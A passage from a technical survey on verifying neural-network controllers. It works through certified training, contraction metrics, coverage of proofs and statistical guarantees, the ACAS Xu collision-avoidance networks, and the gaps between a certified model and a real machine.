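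To check those 100 steps directly, the verifier would have to chain together 100 copies of the controller network. With the certificate, it checks only one step, which involves one copy of the controller and two of V. Mandal and colleagues still keep both networks small because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Fixing the values of goal and unsafe states also reduces what the network has to learn. Simple tests can often recognise these states, so a wrapper around the network assigns a fixed low value to goal states and a fixed high value to unsafe ones. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction. The second condition also becomes easier to meet for steps that enter the goal, because V is low there from the start, whereas a freshly initialised network might assign some goal states a high value.

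For harder tasks, Mandal and colleagues train a sequence of certificates separately and verify them jointly. They applied these methods to a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to increase a reward. The properties they verified include reaching the destination and never exceeding a speed limit given by a nonlinear formula.

### Training against the verifier's bounds

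Certified training changes the loss so that it also covers the states between samples. The program computes a bound that holds for a whole region, instead of evaluating the condition at individual states, and trains the network to push that bound below zero.

Suppose a learner is training a controller u = p − qv for the pendulum, and the motor must never add energy at speeds v from 0.05 to 2. Training has reached p = 0.05 and q = 0.9. If the program samples speeds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, v·u is negative at every sample, so the loss is zero and the learner has nothing to correct. But the motor still adds energy at speeds below 0.0556, which violates the requirement between 0.05 and 0.0556.

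The upper bound on u over the whole interval is 0.05 − 0.9·0.05 = 0.005. Multiplying this by the highest speed gives an upper bound of 0.01 on v·u. This bound is positive, so training on it continues. When p has fallen to 0.04, u is at most −0.005 and v·u is at most −0.00025 at every speed in the range. The loss is then zero, which proves that v·u is negative throughout the range, provided the program computes its bounds soundly.

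Certified training reduces both real violations and looseness in the bound, so it favours networks that are easy to verify. These networks may perform somewhat worse as a result.

### A ten-variable drone

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use certified training to produce a controller and a contraction metric together. Their example is a four-rotor drone with ten state variables: three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three orientation angles. The controller sets how fast the thrust and the angles change.

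The metric appears several times in the contraction condition, which loosens the bounds computed for it. Harapanahalli and colleagues rearrange the formula to avoid some of this repetition. In an example with one state variable, bounding the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive. The rearranged form equals the usual form at every state, but bounding it gives a range from −5 to 0, which proves the condition.

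For the drone, the condition involves a matrix with 100 entries, and bound propagation gives a range for each entry. The program must show that every matrix within these ranges satisfies the condition. Setting each entry to one end of its range gives more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. A theorem that Jiří Rohn published in 1994 reduces these to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

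Training starts with a box one hundredth of the final size and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero. The final box covers positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 along each axis, roll and pitch from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees, and thrust within a third of the drone's weight. Any two neighbouring motions in the box approach each other at a rate of at least 0.1 in the learned metric. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

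To follow a planned path x\* with planned commands u\*, the drone uses

u = π(x) − π(x\*) + u\*

where π is the trained network. This requires only two evaluations of the network, whereas the general method of Manchester and Slotine has to find a shortest path under the metric while the machine is running. The simpler rule works only if the metric meets an extra condition on the directions in which the commands act. For the drone, it is enough that the metric depends on position and velocity but not on thrust or orientation.

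The certified box is large, but the tracking guarantee doesn't cover every start in it. As with the pendulum, the proof requires a tube around the plan that stays inside the contraction region. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple way to size this tube from the bounds on the metric's eigenvalues, which are 1 and 50 here. If the plan is to hover level in the middle of the box, the nearest edge is at a tilt of 0.39 radians. Dividing 0.39 by the overshoot factor, √50, gives a guaranteed starting distance of about 0.055, which is a position error of 5.5 centimetres or a tilt of 3 degrees. The true tube may be much wider, but measuring it requires searching for shortest paths under the learned metric.

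Harapanahalli and colleagues also simulated the controller in conditions well beyond those this guarantee covers. They started 100 drones from random states in the box and had them follow a knot-shaped path. Some left the box, but the controller brought them back and onto the path. This is encouraging evidence, but it does not extend the proof.

There is also no proof that motions stay in the box and no limit on the controller's commands. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both as future work.

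The drone is also a relatively easy case for a system with ten variables. Its law of motion is nonlinear only in thrust, roll and pitch, and the program had to divide the box only along roll and pitch, into 100 pieces. The model also assumes that the angles change at exactly the commanded rates, so it leaves out the drone's resistance to turning and its motor delay.

### Finding the edge of the region

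Enlarging a box step by step works only while the larger box is certifiable. No controller can make motions settle from beyond its region of attraction, so it helps to know where that region ends. A method named after the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov looks for a function V that starts at zero at the target and satisfies

V' = −h(x)·(1 − V)

where h is positive away from the target. Such a function stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary.

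For the earlier example x' = −x + x³, V = x² is a solution. Its rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²), which has the required form with h = 2x². V reaches 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, the boundary of the region of attraction. The earlier choice, x²/2, proves the same region, but its values don't show where the boundary lies.

For most systems nobody can solve Zubov's equation exactly, but an approximate solution can still guide training. In a 2025 paper on two-stage learning of stabilising controllers, Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong, Bin Hu and Huan Zhang use Zubov's idea to choose training samples. Their method also expands the training domain repeatedly, so training doesn't have to start with the full region.

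### Certificates from a language model

LLM2Cert replaces numerical training with a language model that proposes certificates as formulas, which solvers or Lean then check. Its controllers are also formulas, so it does not certify neural networks. It is included here because it uses the same loop of proposals and counterexamples, and because Cao and colleagues compared it with tools that train networks.

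The method verified 63 of the 105 systems when the language model had only one attempt at each problem. Letting the model respond to counterexamples and failed proofs raised that to 81. With this feedback, the method verified 57 systems when solvers were the only checkers and 60 when Lean was the only checker.

The solvers and Lean succeed on different problems. Cao and colleagues ran each checker on all 81 successful certificates. The solvers verified all 41 certificates for systems with polynomial equations, in 1.65 seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean verified 34 of those 40 but took more than ten minutes on average for each. The language model repaired more of the proofs Lean rejected when it was given more detailed feedback. Of 26 failed first attempts, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's full error output, and 21 when the program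 organised the errors and suggested relevant theorems.

Five other tools supported 51 of the systems between them. They verified 19 by their own standards, while LLM2Cert verified 40 under exact conditions. When Cao and colleagues applied the same exact conditions to the 19 certificates, 11 passed. Some of the tools had left out a neighbourhood of the target or accepted small numerical tolerances. A certificate that didn't pass the stricter check isn't necessarily wrong, because several of the checks were inconclusive. The comparison supports the claim that formulas are easier to verify than neural networks more strongly than the claim that language models are better at finding certificates. The other tools also verified two systems that LLM2Cert did not.

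Cao and colleagues built the benchmark partly because published collections contain few hard problems. They gathered 233 records and kept 80 after removing duplicates, close variants and systems that were simpler than they looked. Only 7 of the 80 had five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues then extended 11 existing problems and wrote 14 new ones, each with five to ten variables.

LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 published systems but only 8 of the 14 new ones. The language model's training data may have included solutions for some of the published systems, but the new systems are also larger, so either could explain the difference. Given the sizes of the new systems, at least two of the eight it verified have seven or more variables.

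Some of the published problems are easier than controlling any real machine. Of the 32 safety tasks from BarrierBench, an earlier benchmark, 17 give the controller a separate, unlimited command for every state variable. On the pendulum, one of these commands would change the angle directly, without first changing the speed. A controller with these commands can cancel the law of motion and replace it with x' = −x, which makes every state shrink towards zero. Cao and colleagues limited the commands in their extended versions of three of these tasks.

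### Monotone systems

The drone and LLM2Cert results cover systems with at most ten variables, but Alavi and colleagues certify systems with thousands. They do this for monotone systems, in which each step preserves the order between states. Road traffic can behave this way. If every road has at least as many cars in one scenario as in another, that will still be true a minute later.

Alavi and colleagues' method also requires the unsafe set to be upper-closed, which means that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. An unsafe set defined by a limit on the number of cars on a road has this property. They prove that if such a system is safe, it has a barrier certificate B that is itself monotone. They train a neural network whose structure forces it to be monotone, so the search covers only monotone functions.

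Monotonicity means that checking the certificate takes much less computation. Consider a box of traffic states in which each of 1,000 roads has between 10 and 12 cars. The box has 2<sup>1000</sup> corners, but the corner with 12 cars on every road leads to the worst next state. If B is low enough one step after that corner, under the largest disturbance, it is also low enough one step after any other state in the box, so one simulator run is enough to check the whole box. The program needs to check only boxes along the boundary of the safe set, and under certain assumptions about how it divides the states, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables.

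Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Their method requires a simulator and a reason to believe that the system is monotone, but not the system's equations. If the system is not monotone, checking one corner of a box of states is no longer enough to cover the whole box.

The pendulum is not monotone. The state of a rod at rest at angle 0.5 is at least as large in both variables as that of a rod hanging still, but a moment later gravity has given the raised rod a negative speed while the hanging rod's speed is still zero. Any machine that swings back towards a resting position breaks the order in the same way.

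Alavi and colleagues note that a larger monotone system can represent any system by separating the effects that preserve the order from those that reverse it. This can be expensive in precision. For the pendulum, one version of the larger system has four variables, an upper and a lower bound for each of angle and speed. Gravity pulls back less at smaller angles, so the upper bound on speed has to use the lower bound on angle. Near the bottom, the gaps g in angle and w in speed then follow

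g' = w and w' = g − w

These gaps grow like e<sup>0.618t</sup>, the rate at which a rod falls away from upright. The real pendulum settles, but its bounds keep moving apart, so this embedding cannot prove that the pendulum stays near the bottom.

### The scale reached so far

| Work | System | State variables | What was certified | Time or effort | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone with a neural controller | 10 | Neighbouring motions converge inside a fixed box | 644 seconds, including training | No timed comparison |
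| Cao and colleagues | 105 systems, with formulas as certificates | Up to 10 | Stability or safety for 81 of them, each on its own domain | 472 seconds on average per success | 40 of 51 shared systems, against 19 for five other tools |
| Alavi and colleagues | Monotone traffic network | 1,000 | Safety, for upper-closed unsafe sets | Simulator runs grow in proportion to the variables | Other methods failed to converge or ran out of memory |
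| Alavi and colleagues | Monotone oscillator network | 13,659 | Safety, for upper-closed unsafe sets | As above | As above |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the certified properties and the shapes of the regions differ. Harapanahalli and colleagues' time includes training two networks on one desktop computer, while Cao and colleagues' average covers only successful runs and includes calls to a commercial language model. The number of variables is also a poor measure of difficulty, as the drone and the unlimited commands in BarrierBench show.

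Without monotonicity, the largest system in these results with a certified neural controller has ten state variables. Even a simple rigid model of a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints needs 36, with 18 for the positions of its body and joints and 18 for their speeds. The corner check that took 1,024 combinations for the drone would take 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, for each piece of the region. The bounds would probably also be looser, so the program would have to divide the region into more pieces.

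Walking also breaks the drone proof's assumption that the law of motion is smooth. The forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and again if it slips. A certificate would have to cover every combination of feet on the ground and every switch from one combination to another. Monotonicity is unlikely to help, because legs swing much like the pendulum.

The controllers in this section receive the state directly, as exact numbers. If a vehicle's controller receives camera images instead, the closed loop includes everything that turns the vehicle's position into an image, such as the light, the weather and the other objects on the road. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and even a verifier that could handle so many inputs would need a description of which images can occur. To certify the whole loop, an engineer would need either a model of how the images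 are produced or a proven limit on the error in the vehicle's estimate of its state.

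## Coverage

Coverage is the share of states, disturbances, properties, time and implementation layers to which the evidence applies. Two controllers can both have a verified certificate even though one certificate holds for every state the machine will encounter and the other for only a few. An engineer has to specify all five dimensions of coverage, because a gap in any one can make the other four irrelevant.

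| Axis | What the engineer has to state | The pendulum's energy proof |
|---|---|---|
| States | The starting states that the claim includes | Every state in the eye-shaped region, where E is below 2 |
| Disturbances | The outside influences allowed, and their limits | None, so nobody may push the rod |
| Properties | The behaviour that the proof establishes | The rod settles at the bottom |
| Time horizon | How long the claim holds | Forever, but with no deadline for settling |
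| Implementation layers | The parts of the real machine that the proof includes | The equations only, with exact numbers and a perfect motor |

Extending a certificate in one respect often weakens it in another. If a turning force of up to 0.1 may act on the rod, the claim that the rod settles at the bottom is false for every starting state, because a steady push holds it about 6 degrees to one side. The contraction metric still proves the weaker property that the rod ends up within 14 degrees of hanging straight down, for starting states that fill about 17.5% of the box.

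The length of time a guarantee covers is easy to overlook. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that tools for analysing a network together with its machine usually give guarantees that last seconds rather than minutes or hours, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. The paper's method starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands at each state and has already been proved safe for unlimited time. A program uses this proof to derive a formula relating the state to the command. A verifier then checks that the network's command satisfies the formula at every state in the envelope's invariant set. If it does, the network issues only commands that the envelope permits, so the unlimited-time guarantee applies to the network too, even though the verifier checked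 only single commands.

On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they listed every region containing counterexamples. Such a list is more useful than the verdict "falsified" alone, because it shows where coverage ends and a fallback controller has to take over.

### What each kind of certificate covers

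An energy certificate covers a sublevel set that motions can't leave, and this set is often smaller than the domain on which the energy conditions hold. Dawson and colleagues state Lyapunov's theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is correct only if no motion leaves the domain. The pendulum's energy E meets the conditions on the whole box, but from about 10% of the starting states in the box, the rod swings over the top and comes to rest a full turn away. A certificate that the rod settles at angle zero can therefore cover at most about 90% of the box.

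A contraction certificate covers only the invariant part of the region where the contraction condition holds. In the power-grid example in Preciado's *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, the condition holds throughout the smallest box, but the invariant set fills only about 43% of it.

A formal proof establishes only the property written into its formula, and only over the domain written there. If the verifier is sound, the proof covers every state in that domain. For instance, the correct controller u = −v satisfies v·u ≤ 0 at every speed, so the proof that the motor never adds energy covers the whole box. It also covers any outside push, because the formula doesn't depend on how the rod moves.

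### The pendulum's certificates on one box

The box has angles from −π to π and speeds from −2 to 2, so its area is 8π, or about 25.1. Each certificate's share of the box is the area of its set divided by 8π.

At angle a, the eye has a height of 4cos(a/2). Integrating this over all angles gives an area of exactly 16, and 16/(8π) is 2/π, or about 64%.

The contraction condition depends only on the angle and holds up to 82.3 degrees either side of hanging, so it covers 82.3/180, or about 46%, of the box. The subset of this strip where E is below √3/2 is invariant. Its height at angle a is 2√(2(cos(a) − 0.134)), and its area is about 5.80, or 23% of the box.

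The repaired energy function W covers the states where W is below 0.875, an area of about 6.46, or 26%. W also bounds the settling time.

| Claim | Set of states | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| The motor never adds energy | The whole box | 100% |
| The rod settles at angle zero (the truth, found by calculation) | All starts that don't go over the top | About 90% |
| The rod settles at angle zero (proved with E) | E below 2 | 64% |
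| Neighbouring motions approach each other for the moment | The contraction strip | 46% |
| The rod settles at a known rate | W below 0.875 | 26% |
| Any two motions converge, at a known rate | E below √3/2 | 23% |

The claims that cover the most of the box are mostly the weakest. Contraction covers 23% of it, about a third as much as the plain energy proof, but the same metric also works for a rod that follows a moving plan, where the energy proof doesn't apply. The 23% is specific to this metric and invariant set, and another metric or a better-shaped set in the same strip might cover more.

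An engineer can also combine certificates. A rod that starts anywhere in the eye loses energy until E is below √3/2, and from then on the contraction rate applies. Together the two certificates cover 64% of the box, although neither limits how long the energy loss takes.

### Why a share of the box can mislead

The share of the box that a certificate covers depends on the choice of box as much as on the certificate. If the speeds ran from −4 to 4, the eye's share would drop from 64% to 32% and the invariant contraction set's from 23% to about 12%, even though the pendulum and both proofs would be unchanged. The strip's share would stay at 46% because the strip includes every speed.

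In practice, coverage depends on where the machine operates. A rod released only from rest, within 60 degrees of hanging, never has more energy than 0.5, so the set that fills 23% of the box covers all of its motion. The same set covers none of the operating range of a rod that has to work near the upright position.

A small uncovered region can also be where the machine spends much of its time. The faulty network from the section on formal proof gives the command u = 0.05 − v and adds energy only at speeds between 0 and 0.05. These speeds make up 1.25% of the box, so the motor brakes properly on the other 98.75% of states. But every swing dies down, and once the rod is nearly still, its speed is in that range about half the time.

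The share of the state space that a certificate covers becomes even harder to interpret as the number of state variables grows. A disc that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, but a ball that touches every side of a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25%. Sublevel sets of energy functions are often roughly ball-shaped, so the certified set for a ten-variable machine may reach the limits of every variable and still cover a tiny share of the volume. Listing the starting conditions that matter and checking that the certified set contains them is more informative for such a machine.

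### Covering a domain with a grid

A verifier such as Preciado's covers the states between grid points by requiring the condition to hold with a margin at each grid point. The margin depends on how fast the condition changes. The condition has the form h(x) ≤ 0, and a Lipschitz bound L means that the values of h at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every state in the domain is within a distance τ of a grid point, and h is at most −Lτ at every grid point, then h is at most zero throughout the domain.

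The pendulum's contraction metric gives an example small enough to do by hand. For a required rate λ, the condition is

h(a) = λ − ½ + (1 − cos(a))/√3 ≤ 0

If the angles run from −1 to 1 radian, h changes by at most 0.486 per radian, and its highest value, at the two ends, is λ − 0.2346. For λ = 0.2, the condition holds with a margin of 0.0346, so τ can be as large as 0.071, and 16 evenly spaced angles are enough for a proof. For λ = 0.23, which gives a slightly stronger claim, the margin is only 0.0046, and the proof needs 107 angles, almost seven times as many.

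In this example only the angle matters, but a grid usually has to cover every state variable. Preciado estimated what this means for learned metrics. For 19 certified metrics on his polynomial system, he divided the room to spare by the Lipschitz bound and found a median ratio of 0.0057. If this ratio stayed the same for larger systems on a box of the same width, the number of grid points would be:

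| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million points a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>5</sup> | A quarter of a second |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | About 3 days |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | About 13,000 years |

He offers these numbers as an illustration, since he measured the ratio only for two variables and nobody has tested whether it stays the same with more. The ratio also ranged from 0.00164 to 0.0145 among the 19 metrics, and with six variables that difference changes the number of points by a factor of almost half a million. He also estimated the room to spare from samples, which can only overstate it. However, a program that splits only the undecided boxes, as alpha-beta-CROWN does, may need far fewer checks than an even grid.

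Changing the controller can also remove the gaps. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding every input to the nearest point of a grid before it reaches the network. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, so a program can try them all without needing a Lipschitz bound. If the program runs the same implementation that will control the machine, the result also covers that implementation's rounding errors. However, the controller becomes coarser, and its command jumps whenever the state crosses from one grid cell to the next.

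### Statistical coverage

Exhaustive methods account for every state in the domain. Statistical methods draw states at random and bound the probability of failure at a stated confidence level. They are attractive for large machines because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

Suppose an engineer draws N starting states independently, runs the machine from each, and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure were ε or more, the chance of this happening would be at most (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one start in a thousand fails, the engineer needs

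0.999<sup>N</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ 2,995

Raising confidence takes fewer extra runs than bounding rarer failures. For a failure rate bound of one in a thousand, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% brings the total to 13,809 runs. Bounding the rate at one in ten thousand takes 29,956 runs at 95% confidence, and each further factor of ten takes ten times as many.

Researchers call a statement of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The "probably" refers to the 95%, and the "approximately" to the one start in a thousand that may still fail.

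The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the controller and certificate before drawing the samples. If a program adjusts a certificate until it fits the samples, success on those samples is weaker evidence. The scenario approach corrects for this when the fitting problem is convex. For a certificate with ten adjustable numbers, the same guarantee requires about 15,700 samples instead of 2,995.

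Conformal prediction bounds a measured quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. An engineer might record how far the rod overshoots in 99 runs and take the 95th smallest value. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its overshoot has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than that value, whatever the distribution of overshoots. This probability is an average over starting states, so the bound could fail every time for one rare kind of start and the 95% guarantee would still hold overall.

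Whether a program samples states or whole motions also matters. If the energy condition fails at fewer than one in a thousand sampled states, more than one motion in a thousand could still fail, because each motion passes through many states and one bad state may be enough to invalidate the energy argument. Bounding the fraction of failed motions requires sampling whole motions, and those samples cover only the time simulated.

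All of these guarantees apply to the distribution from which the samples came. If deployment makes some states more common, by a factor of at most R, the bound on the failure probability is multiplied by R. For example, if an engineer samples the pendulum's box evenly but then operates the pendulum in only one hundredth of it, R is 100, and a bound of one failure in a thousand becomes one in ten. If the deployed machine reaches states that the sampling could never have produced, no such R exists and there is no guarantee. An exhaustive proof, by contrast, holds at every state in its domain, however often that state occurs.

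### The neural networks for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. It can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for the system's table of scores at 4 gigabytes or more, even after heavy reduction, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. These networks have become a standard test for verifiers, and the studies of them differ greatly in what they cover.

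Many studies check properties of single networks. One such property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest of the five scores when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. (The advice with the lowest score is chosen.) According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), this property fails for 34 of the 45 networks. A verifier usually stops at one counterexample, which doesn't show whether the fault affects a single point or half the domain. The paper's method instead bounds the share of failing inputs, and for one network it found at least 2.35%. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, and the gap between them is the part of the domain that the method leaves undecided.

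In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) used the original table as the specification instead of a few selected properties. Their program divides the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table also gives for that box. In flight, the system uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeded and a stored extract of the table in the rest. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks took up between 122 and 218 megabytes and the stored extracts less than 0.2 megabytes.

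The hybrid covers every point of its domain, including those between the table's entries, but the domain is narrow. The proof includes only aircraft at the same height, with speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes to check. The property also compares the hybrid only with the table, so a perfect copy would repeat any bad advice the table gives. Jeannin and colleagues found their counterexamples in an ACAS X table, not in a network.

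Christensen and colleagues built similar hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the network with the table at every grid point and stored each mismatch. The networks in the best designs matched at least 97% of the table's entries, and the hybrids matched all of them. This comparison covers only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues verified whole boxes. A real encounter almost never falls on a grid point, so the 100% match carries over to flight only if the system rounds its inputs to the grid. The two test systems are also up to 10,000 times smaller than the full specification.

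None of this work shows that the aircraft avoid each other, because a network can advise a turn whenever one is required and still advise it too late. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system.

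The analysis works backwards from collisions. It first divides all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, a program computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks there to see which of those positions would have led to the required turn. It repeats this step until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. If the chain reaches that distance, a normal encounter can end in a collision. The analysis rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite.

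The program found collisions within a minute, and they still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the path.

Narrowing the domain made a proof possible. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program proved in about 32 minutes that the version with rounding is safe against intruders of any speed in the system's range. The proof covers 18% of the aircraft's own speed range. It doesn't extend to the original networks without rounding, which failed again at speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

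Bak and Tran also measured how well random testing would have done. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height and another 100 in which the height difference was shrinking:

| Encounters | Collisions per batch, on average | Highest own speed in a collision, random tests | Highest own speed in a collision, backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal height | 17.07 | 452 feet per second | 882 feet per second |
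| Height difference shrinking | 0.07 | 343 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

At equal height, about one random encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision. An engineer who ran the 2,995 tests from the earlier calculation would see no collisions about 97% of the time. The engineer would correctly conclude that fewer than one encounter in a thousand fails, but would not learn that the system can steer an aircraft into a collision. When the height difference was shrinking, even a full batch of 1.5 million encounters would usually include no collisions.

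These results concern an early prototype, and Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so the results don't show whether the original table would fail in the same encounters. They do show how much the properties of a single network differ from the property that matters.

### Vacuous coverage

A proof can be correct and cover every state but still be nearly useless because the property it proves is too weak. The claim that the pendulum's motor never adds energy holds on the whole box for u = −v, but it also holds for a motor that is switched off. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires the system to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, so a network that always turns towards the intruder would pass.

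Statistical results can be just as weak. Ten runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the machine fails in less than 26% of runs, and few people would accept a machine that might fail that often.

A claim of the form "if A, then B" is also true when A never happens. For example, a proof that the pendulum brakes hard whenever its speed exceeds 3 succeeds on the box for any controller, because no speed in the box exceeds 2.

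A typing error can also make a claim vacuous. In the earlier check of the pendulum's sublevel set, every state has to satisfy either W ≥ 0.875 or W' ≤ −0.4W. If the engineer types 0 instead of 0.875, the first condition holds everywhere, because W is never negative. The verifier then returns "verified" for every controller, and this answer is sound for the condition as typed.

A simple way to catch such errors is to run the same check on a controller that should fail. For the pendulum, one such controller is u = +v, which pushes the rod in whichever direction it is already moving. The verifier finds a counterexample at angle 0 and speed 1, where W is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 1.5, if the formula contains 0.875, but it wrongly passes the controller if the formula contains 0.

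## From the certified model to the working machine

A verifier that accepts a certificate has proved something about equations. Concluding from this that a machine is safe takes six further premises:

1. The model bounds the machine's real behaviour.
2. The controller receives a good enough measurement of the state.
3. Commands reach the actuator in time.
4. The actuator can deliver them.
5. The deployed code computes the function that the verifier checked.
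6. The machine stays inside the certified region.

If one of these is false, the certificate is still valid, but the machine may be dangerous.

### Model error

Real machines rarely follow their equations exactly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a vehicle heading straight for a wall, with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. At distance d it can still stop if its speed is at most √(2d), so at distance 2 the limit is 2. Suppose the ground slopes towards the wall and adds an acceleration of 0.2 that the model leaves out. The vehicle can then decelerate at only 0.8. If it starts braking at distance 2 and speed 2, it hits the wall at speed 0.89, even though that starting state is safe according to the proof.

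The usual remedy is to add a bounded unknown term w to the model and require the safety condition to hold for every permitted value of w. If the condition is linear in w and the permitted values form a box, a program needs to check only the corners of the box. If w lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the speed limit at distance 2 falls from 2 to 1.79. The safe set shrinks, and the engineer still has to justify the 0.2 from measurements. For contraction metrics, Preciado's theorem gives the size of error that a certificate's margin can absorb. Engineers can also build a more detailed model, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate than the simpler one.

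### Measurement error

If someone wires the pendulum's speed sensor backwards, the controller receives −v instead of v. Its command becomes +v, and the energy rises at the rate v² instead of falling.

Smaller errors are easier to handle. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the sensors and their software output a box of possible states that always contains the true one. Its method corrects the controller's commands so that the true state stays in the safe set, wherever it is in the box. This holds even if part of the box later leaves the safe set, as long as the whole box started inside. The calculation needs one constraint for each face of the safe set, however many disturbances act on the machine. An earlier method needed 2<sup>p</sup> constraints for p disturbances, or 1,024 for ten.

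The guarantee holds only if the box contains the true state. A reversed wire breaks that assumption, so the machine needs a separate check, such as comparing the measured speed with the change in the measured angle.

### Late commands

A braking command that arrives late can add energy to the pendulum. If the motor applies −v after a delay τ, the energy changes at the rate −v(t)·v(t − τ), which is positive whenever the rod has reversed direction during the delay. For small swings, the rod still settles if the delay is shorter than about 0.97 units of time. With a longer delay, the swings grow. An undamped swing there and back takes 6.28 units, so a delay of less than a sixth of that is enough to make the energy certificate's conclusion false.

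An engineer can include the delay in the model and prove the claim again, or make sure a new command is ready before the old one stops being safe. The second approach requires knowing how long the old command will remain safe, which a 2026 method described below addresses.

### What the motor can deliver

Suppose the pendulum's motor can deliver a torque of at most 1. It then applies a torque of −v at speeds up to 1 and brakes with a constant torque of 1 at higher speeds. As with the weaker motor in the section on energy certificates, the energy still never rises, and the rod settles from every state in the eye-shaped region.

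The contraction argument fails wherever the motor saturates. Take two rods at the same angle, both moving faster than 1, with speeds that differ by a small amount β. Both motors apply the same torque, so nothing reduces the difference in speed, and the faster rod pulls ahead. With the metric M from the section on contraction, the matrix in the condition becomes

A<sup>T</sup>M + MA = [[−c, 1 − c], [1 − c, 1]]

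where c is again cos(a). The last entry is positive, so the squared distance between the rods grows at the rate β². No other constant metric would work either. A constant metric can shrink all gaps only if every small patch of states shrinks in area, and with a saturated motor these areas stay the same.

The remedy is to keep the motor out of saturation. In the set of states around the hanging position where E is below 0.5, the speed is below 1, and no motion leaves the set because the energy never rises. The set lies within 60 degrees of hanging, so the original contraction proof applies, with a rate of at least 0.21. Its area is about 3.25, or 13% of the box, compared with 23% for an unlimited motor. No larger sublevel set of E avoids saturation, because each one includes states where the rod passes the bottom at a speed above 1. Rods that start elsewhere in the eye lose energy until they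 enter the smaller set, then converge too.

### The deployed code

A controller that is correct on paper can still fail in software. Suppose a programmer stores the pendulum's speed in a single signed byte, in steps of 0.01. The byte holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, so a speed of 1.5 wraps around to −1.06. The motor then applies full torque in the direction the rod is already moving, when under the verified formula it would brake. Rounding errors are a milder version of the same problem.

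Such a fault was the immediate cause of the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, when an operand error shut down its inertial guidance system (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021, *Certified Control*).

Engineers can verify the code itself, but this takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, whose verification took about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Safety should therefore depend on as little code as possible.

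### Leaving the certified region

A knock can move a machine out of the region its certificate covers. If the pendulum passes the bottom at speed 0.9 and a knock adds 0.3, its energy rises to 0.72 and the contraction proof no longer applies. The energy proof still applies and shows that the rod will return. If a knock takes the speed above 2, neither proof applies.

Engineers usually write down the conditions under which a system is fit to operate, known as its operational design domain. A gust of wind can still push the machine outside these conditions, so it also needs a way to detect that it is approaching the limit and respond. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that replaces the controller's command with a safe one when a checked condition is about to fail. Because the main controller no longer has to be correct, the safety argument doesn't have to cover most of the code.

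### Simplex

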